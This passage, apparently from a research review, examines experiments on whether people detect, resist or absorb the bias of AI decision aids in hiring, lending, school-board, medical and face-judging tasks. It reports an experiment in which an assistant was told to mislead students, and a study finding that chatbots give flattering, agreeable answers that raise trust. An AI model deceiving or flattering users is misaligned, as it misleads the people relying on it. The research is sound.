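Even a third may be an overestimate. The question strongly hinted at the answer by naming German applicants, so a participant who had never thought about nationality could have worked it out on the spot by recalling the finalists. The researchers did not first ask an open question, such as whether anything about the scores seemed wrong. However, participants saw only four Turkish applicants in all, and a recruiter who uses an aid for months would have many more chances to spot a pattern.

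More evidence does not always help. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021) gave 63 American business students 100 real past loan applications, split at random into a "Purple" and an "Orange" group. Over ten rounds, the students decided which loans to approve with the help of predictions that the researchers had manipulated. The biased predictions wrongly rejected 60% of the good Purple loans and 20% of the good Orange ones, and wrongly approved 20% of the bad Purple loans and 60% of the bad Orange ones.

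After every round, the students saw how each loan had turned out. Even so, those with biased predictions did not rate the AI significantly lower on treating all applicants equally (4.8 out of 7) than those with unbiased predictions (5.1). With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Nine more students, who had extra time for each round, rated the biased predictions 4.1. This hints that time pressure makes bias harder to notice, but the group was too small to establish it.

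The colours may also have made the bias harder to see. Participants in the German experiment knew that employers sometimes discriminate against Turkish applicants, but people have no reason to suspect that a lender is prejudiced against Purple applicants.

### Whether noticing lowers trust

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked participants to rate the aid from 1 to 5 for fairness and other qualities, but did not measure trust directly. Among users of the biased aid, ratings differed greatly between those who reported the bias and those who did not.

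| Average rating of the biased aid | Reported the bias | Did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2.44 | 3.80 |
| Objectivity | 2.73 | 3.92 |
| Performance | 3.39 | 4.07 |

People who missed the bias rated the biased aid about as fair as users of the unbiased aid rated theirs (3.67).

These ratings could mean that noticing the bias lowered people's opinion of the aid, or that people with a low opinion of the aid were quicker to report a bias. There is evidence for both. The researchers assigned the bias at random, and the average fairness rating was 3.67 without it and 3.24 with it, so the bias itself must have lowered people's opinion somewhat.

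Among people who used the biased aid, those who reported the bias rated algorithms in general 39 out of 100 for fairness, while those who did not rated them 51. If noticing the bias had caused this difference, the average rating among all users of the biased aid should have been about five points lower than among users of the unbiased one, but the averages were almost equal, at 45.9 and 46.5. It seems likelier that people who already considered algorithms unfair were more inclined to notice or report the bias, much as people who distrusted AI were quicker to call an automated fact-checker biased.

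Trust can also fall even when people do not notice unfairness. The students who received biased loan predictions reported 15% less trust in the AI than the others, although they thought it was almost as fair. Luong and colleagues conclude that the students recognised the bias implicitly.

A simpler explanation is that the students noticed the errors. The biased predictions were right 60% of the time and the unbiased ones 80%, and the students saw these results after every round. They had good reason to trust the biased predictions less, even if the errors had fallen equally on both groups. A lender who distrusts predictions only because they are often wrong would not know to recheck the rejections of Purple applicants in particular.

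### Correcting scores without seeing the pattern

In the German hiring experiment, participants made larger changes to the biased aid's scores (11.82 points on average) than to the unbiased aid's (9.45 points). The difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.005), but the aid's bias explains less than 2% of the variation in how much people edited. Participants changed the scores a good deal even when there was no bias to correct.

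The extra changes mostly worked against the bias. On average, people raised the scores of Turkish applicants slightly and lowered those of their German counterparts. Users of the biased aid narrowed the gap within the German-Turkish pairs by about four points more than users of the unbiased one, which undid less than half of the penalty. Some of this narrowing may be an artefact of the scale, since a score of 80 has more room to rise than a score of 90. The changes also varied widely, and for every applicant some participants raised the score while others lowered it.

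For both jobs, people who made larger changes were no more likely to report the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that participants adjusted scores that did not fit an applicant's qualifications without recognising that the mismatches had a common cause. Participants may also have noticed the unequal treatment but hesitated to call it bias.

Dissatisfaction with the two finalists did go with noticing.

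| Share of biased-aid users who reported the bias | Dissatisfied with the finalists | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 43 of 83 (52%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Software developer | 40 of 73 (55%) | 14 of 57 (25%) |

According to the paper's abstract, relying less on the algorithm led people to notice the bias more. Only the dissatisfaction result supports this, as the score changes showed no such link. That result also does not show whether people became dissatisfied or noticed the bias first. A participant who saw two German finalists and thought of the equally good Turkish applicants would have been dissatisfied because they had noticed the bias.

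Dissatisfaction is also a doubtful measure of reliance. Participants could complain about the finalists but could not replace them, so their answers were closer to opinions of the aid than to decisions. Most complaints were not about origin. Of the 286 times participants were dissatisfied across both versions of the aid, they asked for more experienced applicants 101 times and for applicants from different backgrounds 44 times.

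### Following the aid when candidates are equally good

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement with a biased aid. They recruited 528 Americans online to screen résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to catch participants who were not paying attention.

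The recommendations were simulated. In the six conditions, participants saw no advice, neutral advice that recommended one candidate from each group, or one of four kinds of biased advice, which was either moderately or severely biased and either followed racial stereotypes or went against them. Severely biased advice always recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate level of bias, the researchers first measured how often three real language models preferred White candidates in a similar task. They told participants only that the study was about whether AI agreed with people and saved them time.

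Everyone had to choose three people, so any selection without the unqualified candidate contained two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often White candidates were the majority.

| Advice | Aid favoured White candidates | People did, high-status jobs | People did, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
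| Moderate, for White candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

People chose the groups about equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the aid's. They measurably resisted the advice only when it was severely biased, and even then they chose the group it favoured up to 90% of the time.

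The 90% is how often White candidates were the majority of those chosen for interviews, not their share of all interviews. It implies that the average White candidate got an interview 95% of the time and the average candidate from the other group 55% of the time, which is still a severe disparity between people with equally good résumés.

Participants had to choose three of four suitable candidates and had little reason to prefer one over another. Using the recommendation to break the tie was therefore sensible in any single scenario, but the harm lies in the pattern across scenarios. People might resist a biased recommendation more often when candidates differ clearly in quality, though real recruiters also face many near-ties.

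The researchers started with 2,300 scenarios. They removed 345 in which the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate and 429 affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

### Following advice that people rate poorly

After the screening, participants rated the quality of the AI's recommendations and their importance to the decisions. People who thought the advice good or important tended to follow its bias more, but those who gave it low ratings could still be influenced. When the aid recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, people who rated its advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice.

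The effect of the bias depended on its direction. Among people who said the recommendations were not important, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was the more obvious of the two. That would fit the three steps, since people can discount a bias once they see it. But the paper's main analysis doesn't measure whether anyone noticed. Participants may also have seen the counter-stereotypical advice as an effort to promote diversity and been content to go along with it.

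These results come from an exploratory analysis that selected the best predictors from a longer list, so they need confirmation. Participants also rated the AI's quality only once, after seeing neutral, moderate and severe advice, so someone who rated it "poor" may have had only one of the three in mind.

Wilson and colleagues recommend teaching people to notice bias, and cite the German experiment as evidence that people rely less on an aid once they notice it is biased. The experiment only partly supports this recommendation, because the score changes did not predict whether people noticed bias.

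### Taking an implicit association test first

Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. If someone sorts faster when high-status words share a key with White names than when they share one with Black names, that person probably associates high status more strongly with White people than with Black people. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

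According to the paper, taking the test first could raise selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by 13%. For high-status jobs, people who took it first favoured Black candidates 13.0% more and Hispanic candidates 12.7% more. For low-status jobs, they favoured Asian candidates 12.6% less.

The evidence for this is weak. Task order significantly changed the overall relationship between a job's status and the candidates people favoured (p = 0.006), but no comparison between individual conditions was significant, so the 13% is only a trend. That figure also includes choices made both with and without advice, so it does not show that the test helped people resist a biased aid.

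Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. If the trend is real, the test may have worked by reminding them that racial stereotypes exist, in which case a simpler reminder might work as well.

### Why people pass on one aid's bias and reduce another's

People adopt the bias of some aids more than others. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment in which online workers read eight real professional biographies at a time and tried to pick the four people who belonged to a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four came from an easily confused occupation, such as physician. Men and women were equally represented.

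Some workers had no help, while others saw recommendations from one of two real machine-learning models or from a random picker. One model was a neural network, and the other was a simpler "bag of words" model, which uses the words a text contains but ignores their order. The screen looked the same in every case and did not explain the recommendations.

The table shows how much more often each method correctly picked women than men, in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

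| | Surgeon | Paralegal | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | −6 | +9* | +10* |
| Neural network alone | −7* | +11* | +3 |
| People with the neural network | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| Bag of words alone | −16* | +23* | +4 |
| People with the bag of words | −16* | +15* | +7 |

People who used the neural network showed no significant gender gap in any of the six occupations studied, although the network itself had a gap in three of them. People who used the bag-of-words model adopted all of its bias against female surgeons and much of its bias towards female paralegals.

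The difference may come from how readily people accepted each model's mistakes. They accepted 70% to 81% of the bag of words model's mistakes, depending on the occupation, compared with 50% to 66% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a simple model's reasoning easier to grasp, but the participants never saw that reasoning. The simple model's mistakes may have looked plausible because a physician's biography full of surgical terms can mislead a human reader too.

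Individual figures from this experiment warrant caution. People who received random recommendations showed a significant 13-point gap against female surgeons, even though the recommendations themselves had no significant gap. Also, finding a significant gap with one model but not with another does not prove that the gaps differ.

People were right more often with the bag of words (66% to 75%) than with the neural network (61% to 70%), but the bag of words also made their decisions more biased, so an employer choosing between these models would face a trade-off. The experiment did not measure trust or whether people noticed the gender gap in the recommendations.

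In the loan experiment, students who were given biased predictions adopted roughly a fifth to a quarter of the aid's bias. The aid's own error rates differed by 40 percentage points between Purple and Orange applicants. Compared with students given unbiased predictions, these students had a gap between the two groups that was 8 points larger for wrongly rejected loans and 10.4 points larger for wrongly approved ones.

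Several features of the task may have helped the students resist the biased predictions. They decided on each loan before seeing the prediction, lost money for approving bad loans, and learned the outcomes after each round. In the last five rounds, by overriding some of the biased predictions, students earned the lender an average of $4,546 more per round than those predictions alone would have. Students who had the unbiased, more accurate predictions also overrode some, and earned the lender $2,395 less than the predictions alone would have.

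Most of these participants were students or online workers, and professionals may behave differently. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, according to a summary from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not bias by nationality.

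That result could reflect inattention rather than trust in whatever the machine recommends. The first summary of the project, from EU Policy Lab (2024), reported that the professionals had largely ignored the advice. Someone who pays little attention to an aid will follow a fair one and an unfair one equally often, without noticing anything about either. The advice must still have had some influence, since the fair version reduced gender bias.

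Recruiters may produce lists of candidates that are fairer by gender than an automatic system's when they take their time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists from a real recruitment platform. The lists that recruiters made by searching a database of CVs were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching, and more deliberation by the recruiters was associated with fairer results. These recruiters searched for candidates themselves, whereas participants in the résumé experiment saw a recommendation and had four minutes.

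### Feedback and assistants that are always wrong

People should notice more easily that an assistant is wrong every time than that an aid penalises one group, because the fault is simpler. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students adopted an always-wrong assistant's answer only 21% of the time. Other students had an assistant that had been right four times in a row. The assistant then recommended the wrong answer to all 420 students on a question they had answered correctly and with confidence.

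The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each question. They also randomly chose whether the assistant, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, argued for its answer in conversation or gave a one-line recommendation, which is closer to what a hiring aid provides.

| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
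|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One line, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One line, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Only students who received feedback relied less on the assistant that had been wrong. But when feedback had shown the assistant to be right four times, students were more willing to abandon a correct answer on its advice.

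The students without feedback had some ability to recognize bad arguments. When they disagreed with the assistant during the first four conversations, they adopted its view 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They often rejected a false claim, but doing so did not make them more wary of the next one. Participants in the German hiring experiment may have done something similar when they corrected individual scores and still reported no bias.

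In an earlier experiment in the series, even students who learned that the assistant was always wrong could not tell why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. If users cannot tell incompetence from bad intent, they may not respond to the two as differently as theories of trust predict.

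In another experiment, participants also trusted a newer model, GPT-5, before it had any track record. When they disagreed with it in their first conversation, they adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. A recruiter who starts out trusting an aid that much needs feedback to lose that trust, and employers get almost no feedback about the applicants they reject.

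## Experiments on users' own beliefs and biases

A recruiter who gets no feedback can still check the aid's scores against their own beliefs, but the check is only as accurate as those beliefs. If the recruiter thinks that people over fifty are slow to learn, a score that is ten points too low for an older applicant will look about right and an accurate score will look too high, so the recruiter may misjudge whether the aid is biased.

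### A school board and a teacher's score

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments from 2020 and 2021 on how stereotypes affect the use of advice. Participants played members of a school board that could keep only two of three teachers who had finished a trial year, and they chose which contract not to renew.

Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well the teacher would perform. The researchers invented both. They told half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that expert consultants had, and told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

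One evaluation was positive, one mixed and one negative, and the scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher who scored 4 never had the negative evaluation, so participants had to choose between the score and the written evidence. The idea came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who was fired over an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

The table shows how many participants followed the score and dismissed the teacher with the 4.

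| Experiment | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The public followed the algorithm and the experts about equally often, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts. If people deferred to machines in general, both groups should have followed the algorithm more often. In every group, more than three quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

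This does not contradict the cockpit experiments that found strong automation bias. The pilots were busy, while these participants had the conflicting evidence in front of them in a small table. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also point out that pilots use reliable automation every day, which gives them a reason to trust it.

The design can show whether participants treated two sources of advice, or two teachers, differently. It does not show that they relied on the score appropriately, because the task had no right answer and ignoring a score that is 95% accurate may be unwise.

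### Following a score that fits a stereotype

In the March 2020 experiment, the researchers also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half the participants saw a typical Dutch name, and half saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes in the Netherlands.

Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the teacher when she had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The score was 4 in both cases, so the difference came from how participants used it. They showed selective adherence, following the same advice more readily when it matched a stereotype.

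The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Few people followed the score at all, so the comparison is between 47 of 383 people and 35 of 409. The difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers justified on the grounds that they had predicted its direction in advance. The usual two-sided test gives p = 0.083.

Splitting the results by the source of the score raises another doubt.

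| Share who dismissed the lowest-scored teacher | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Public, score from algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, score from experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, score from algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, score from experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Almost all of the gap among the public came from people who thought that experts had produced the score. When the score was attributed to an algorithm, the gap was one percentage point. The two gaps do not differ significantly (p = 0.147), so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat selective adherence as common to both sources. That is a fair reading, but the experiment provides little direct evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

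They had expected the algorithm to make matters worse because they thought its apparent neutrality would give people an excuse to act on their prejudices. If anything, the results suggest the opposite. They review American experiments from 2019 that offer better support for selective adherence to algorithms. In those experiments, members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and they followed an aid more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

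People also tend to hide prejudice in surveys, so selective adherence could be stronger in real decisions than in this one.

### Civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

By the time the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, the Netherlands was in the middle of a scandal about childcare benefits. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its features, to pick out benefit claims with a high risk of fraud. Officials checked the flagged claims by hand. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. The demands led to bankruptcies, mental health problems and broken families.

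The Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, so human checking had failed to remove the algorithm's bias. A parliamentary report in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned in mid-January 2021, shortly before the survey of civil servants began on 2 February.

The civil servants showed no selective adherence. They were less likely to dismiss the lowest-scored teacher when she had the Moroccan name (5.0%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3%). The Moroccan name multiplied the odds of dismissal by 1.50 among the public and by 0.57 among the civil servants. These estimates are far enough apart that the reversal is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

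Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most likely explanation is that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. The civil servants' wariness of the algorithm came mainly from those who had already known that public bodies use algorithms. The published figures imply that this group followed the algorithm at a rate of roughly 4% and the experts at roughly 9%. The 498 who had not known followed the two about equally often (6.9% for the algorithm and 8.8% for the experts).

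This evidence has two weaknesses. Only about 90 civil servants followed the lowest score, so the difference between those who knew about public algorithms and those who did not could be due to chance. The researchers also did not randomly assign who knew, and people who follow news about government algorithms may have distrusted them before the scandal.

The comparison also concerns distrust of algorithms, whereas selective adherence concerns the teacher's name. The civil servants favoured the Moroccan-Dutch teacher about as much when the score came from experts as when it came from the algorithm. Distrust of algorithms therefore cannot explain that result, but a general alertness to discrimination could.

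A wish to look unprejudiced could also explain this result. The civil servants belonged to a survey panel with links to the government, and they answered a few weeks after the country had learned that officials had discriminated against families of Moroccan descent. The survey promised anonymity, but some may have doubted it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge this possibility but consider a sincere reaction more plausible. Their data fit both explanations, because officials who had become fairer would give the same answers as officials who had become more careful about surveys.

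Professional training is a less convincing explanation. Other research has found discrimination among highly trained officials, and training seems more likely to lead to equal treatment than to a preference for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. The civil servants were also older than the public sample (55 on average, compared with about 47), and more of them were highly educated (71%, compared with 49%). But neither age nor education significantly changed the effect of the teacher's name among the public.

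A better test would be to remind a random half of the civil servants about the scandal before they made the decision. This could show whether thinking about a biased algorithm changes how people use advice, although some of those reminded might still be giving guarded answers. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the effect of the scandal had lasted.

### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

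*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three experiments with 1,169 online workers. The workers trusted a model more if it agreed with them about cases they felt sure of.

Participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They made a prediction, saw a simulated model's prediction, and could then change their own. In the first experiment, the first 20 dates were ones that people in an earlier study had felt confident about, even though most people had been wrong about six of them.

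The researchers gave different participants models that matched the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these 20 dates. All three models were right on 14 dates. The model that always agreed with the majority made all six of the majority's mistakes. The model that agreed least was right about those six dates but wrong about six others that most people got right.

Participants did not learn any outcomes. They then all predicted ten harder dates with identical advice, so any difference in reliance came from their experience with the first 20. People who had used the most agreeable model switched to its answer more often than those who had used the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. They followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, and rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable.

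If a user is usually right and makes different mistakes from the aid, frequent agreement suggests that the aid is accurate. Agreement is a poor test when the user and the aid share a bias. A recruiter who undervalues older applicants will often agree with an aid that does the same, and will find a fair aid's scores for older applicants surprisingly high. The recruiter will therefore rely more on the biased aid, which won't correct the recruiter's own bias.

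In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that their model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. This accuracy then affected how much they followed the model, while their earlier agreement with it no longer had a significant effect. Among people whose model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more still thought it more competent and reliable, but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves.

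An overall accuracy figure would still not tell a recruiter which applicants the errors fall on.

The third experiment mixed easy and hard cases. Participants relied on the model less when it disagreed with them about cases they felt sure of, but only if they had also felt sure of the cases where it agreed with them. If they had found those cases doubtful, the disagreement made no significant difference. This result is less secure than the others because the researchers dropped about a quarter of the participants from the analysis to make the groups comparable.

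*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that leading chatbots commonly give flattering, agreeable answers and that these answers increase users' trust. An aid that adapts to its user's opinions would pass the agreement test with every user, whatever their biases.

### Errors that a person might make

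Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, studied the same problem by varying which mistakes the aid made. To find out which questions people usually get wrong, they first asked 305 people to judge whether defendants would reoffend, whether speed daters wanted to meet again, and whether people in photographs were over 21. They then built simulated aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. One kind erred only on the questions people find hardest, another only on those people find easiest, and a third at random.

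In the main experiment, 596 people answered 50 questions with one of these aids. For the first 25, they learned after each question whether they and the aid had been right. Even so, they thought the aid with human-like errors was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the one that erred on easy questions. They also rated it more useful and more predictable.

When people disagreed with the aid that made human-like errors, they switched to its answer 43% of the time, compared with 26% for the aid that erred on easy questions. But they disagreed with the second aid far more often, so it had more influence overall. Out of every 100 questions, people initially disagreed with the aid that made human-like errors on about 26 and switched on 11. They disagreed with the other aid on about 57 and switched on 15.

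The type of error mattered most when the advice was wrong. According to the paper's statistical model, people who disagreed with wrong advice switched to it about 34% of the time if the aid made human-like errors, and about 12% of the time if it erred on easy questions. For correct advice, the figures were about 47% and 36%. People were much better at telling good advice from bad when the aid erred on easy questions.

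These switching rates do not necessarily show greater trust in the human-like aid, because people disagreed with the two aids on different questions. The human-like aid mostly gave the answer most people would give, so those who disagreed with it were usually in the minority and may already have been unsure. The other aid often contradicted answers that nearly everyone found obvious. Lu and Yin avoided this problem by giving everyone the same final questions and advice.

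Real decision aids often learn from past human decisions, so many of their errors will be human-like. In research on the bias blind spot, people could see their own bias in an algorithm's output once they knew what to look for. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not tell participants what to look for, and participants viewed an aid more favorably when it made familiar errors.

An aid can correct its users' mistakes if it makes different ones, and in this experiment such aids improved people's accuracy slightly more. But the improvement also fell further short of what was possible, because people rejected so much of the aids' good advice.

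### Favourable attitudes to AI

Some users also start with an opinion of AI in general. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or AI-generated. A prediction appeared beside each face, supposedly from either other people or an AI. The researchers had invented the predictions, and exactly half were wrong.

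People followed the two sources about equally. Their answers matched the AI's prediction for 48 faces on average and the human prediction for 47. Accuracy was 66% with the AI's guidance and 67% with the human guidance, about the same as the 67% found without guidance in earlier research.

People agreed with 30 of the 40 correct predictions but only 17 of the 40 wrong ones, from which Pearson and colleagues conclude that they used the guidance strategically. But someone who ignored the guidance and was right 67% of the time would agree with about 27 correct predictions and 13 wrong ones. The guidance therefore seems to have added three or four agreements of each kind. On these figures, it drew people towards wrong answers about as strongly as towards right ones, which explains why their accuracy did not change.

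People were also poor at reporting their own reliance. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only 50 of the 80 faces, and those who said they had read it but not used it agreed on 44.

Among participants who thought their guidance came from an AI, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. This result came from responses to negative statements, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Participants who rejected these statements did worse, while agreement with positive statements about AI made no significant difference. In the group with human guidance, neither attitudes to AI nor trust in other people predicted how well participants told the faces apart.

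The analysis does not establish that a favourable view of AI leads people to accept its mistakes. The link was significant in only one of two separately analysed groups, which is weak evidence that the groups differ. Participants also answered the attitude questions after judging the faces, so the experience could have affected their answers. The guidance was right half the time and was not biased against anyone, so the experiment tested how people respond to unreliable advice. Users who are suspicious of AI might be no better than others at noticing that an otherwise accurate aid penalises one group.

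### A skewed aid and neglected base rates

Users can bring errors of reasoning to the task as well as opinions. One is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has only about a 7% chance of having cancer. Many people, including doctors, estimate a much higher chance because they focus on the 80% detection rate and forget how rare the disease is.

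A machine-learning model can make a similar mistake if some conditions are too common in its training data. For *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of invented patients with a cold, influenza and dengue, and another on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. The second model diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers told 46 British adults that colds are extremely common and that Europe had seen only six locally acquired cases of dengue. They then gave the participants 60 cases with advice from each model, and recorded their diagnoses before and after the advice.

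The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right on exactly half of them. Because the models made the same number of errors, differences in reliance came from the pattern of those errors.

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

With the skewed model, people became better at resisting bad advice but almost stopped accepting good advice. Von Felten and colleagues think that participants detected the bias and that some then stopped relying on the model altogether.

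Some of the apparent under-reliance may instead have been a sensible use of base rates. Participants had read that dengue was almost unheard of in Europe, so they had good reason to doubt any diagnosis of dengue. When the patient did have dengue, the scoring counted that doubt as a failure to accept correct advice. The researchers inferred from participants' behaviour that they had noticed the bias, but behaviour alone cannot show whether they had.

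Despite this resistance, the skewed model influenced people. Its advice doubled their odds of choosing dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced model's advice. As the cases went on, people using the skewed model also became more likely to diagnose dengue before seeing the model's advice on a case, while those using the balanced model became less likely to do so.

Von Felten and colleagues describe this as the model's bias compounding the users' own. Participants neglected base rates at the start. They chose influenza about as often as a cold, and dengue about two thirds as often, which is far too often for a disease with six local cases. Skewed advice strengthened this tendency, and balanced advice weakened it. But the researchers decided to examine change over time only after registering their plan, and other mechanisms, such as anchoring on the model's previous answers, could have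 caused the same change. The finding also needs replicating because the study had only 46 participants.

### Bias that remains after the aid has gone

If people's own first answers shift towards an aid's bias, switching off the aid may not remove the bias. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an earlier version of the tissue-sample task used in their research on warnings, where the more common cell colour determines the diagnosis. A simulated AI classified every kind of image correctly except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. The colours were reversed for half the participants.

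The AI's mistakes were easy to see. In the first experiment, with 169 students, people who worked alone misclassified about 7% of these images. Those who used the AI misclassified about 22%, even though they had the rule and the picture in front of them.

In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online first classified 60 images, either alone or with the AI, and then 25 more alone. In the third, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 alone, in either order. The table shows how often they misclassified the images on which the AI was always wrong.

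| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people kept making the AI's mistakes after it stopped advising them. Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's bias, although Vicente and Matute had hoped it would. People who had classified 93% of these images correctly by themselves got more than a third wrong once they had the AI's advice.

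The errors might have persisted because people had stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again. They might also have learned a new rule from the AI about what the disease looks like. Results from images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer, support the second explanation. People who had already worked with the AI classified these images in the direction of its bias more often than others did (3.7 times out of five compared with 2.7 in the third experiment), which carelessness alone would not explain because it would not favour one answer.

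Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the second experiment, 58% of those who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, and in the third about 81% of all participants did. Participants were not asked whether they had recognised the pattern, so some may have thought the errors were random. A recruiter could know that an aid is sometimes wrong and still absorb its bias about older applicants.

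In the first two experiments, but not the third, people who more often made the same mistakes as the AI also thought it was more helpful and accurate, and trusted medical AI more. Trust may have led them to copy the AI's mistakes, or people who missed the mistakes may have had no reason to lose trust.

In all three experiments, participants diagnosed an invented disease they had just learned about. Experienced doctors have firmer ideas of what a disease looks like and might be less likely to inherit a bias from an aid. The unaided part also came within minutes of the aided part, so the results do not show whether an inherited bias would last for weeks.

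### Feedback between people and machines

People can also pass inherited bias back to AI, because their decisions often become the data used to train the next model. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, reports experiments from 2024 with 1,401 people in which this loop made people more biased. Their bias grew significantly more than when people interacted only with other people. Glickman and Sharot say this is because AI systems tend to exaggerate the biases in their data and because people respond to AI differently from how they respond to one another.

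A simple model shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a recruiter scores older applicants 4 points too low, and an aid trained on those scores doubles the bias to 8 points. Suppose also that using the aid moves the recruiter's bias a quarter of the way towards the aid's, to 5 points. If the employer retrains the aid on the new scores, its bias becomes 10 points. The recruiter's bias grows by a quarter each round, and after four rounds it is almost 10 points. If the aid copied the bias without exaggerating it, or if the recruiter's judgement did not shift, the recruiter's bias would stay at 4 points.

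Real hiring would probably be less regular than this. Employers do not retrain an aid on one recruiter's scores, and the bias cannot grow forever. The same process can also improve people's judgements, as better advice did both in this research and in that of von Felten and colleagues.

How much advice influences people seems to depend partly on whether they think it came from AI or a person. According to the news site The Debrief, participants in Glickman and Sharot's research were less influenced when they thought the judgements came from another person, which the researchers attribute to an expectation that AI is more accurate. However, participants from the Dutch public and the people who judged faces followed advice about equally whether they thought it came from a machine or from people. Telling users that a human produced the scores would therefore be an unreliable way to make them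 more careful.

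## Field evidence from courts, child welfare and lending

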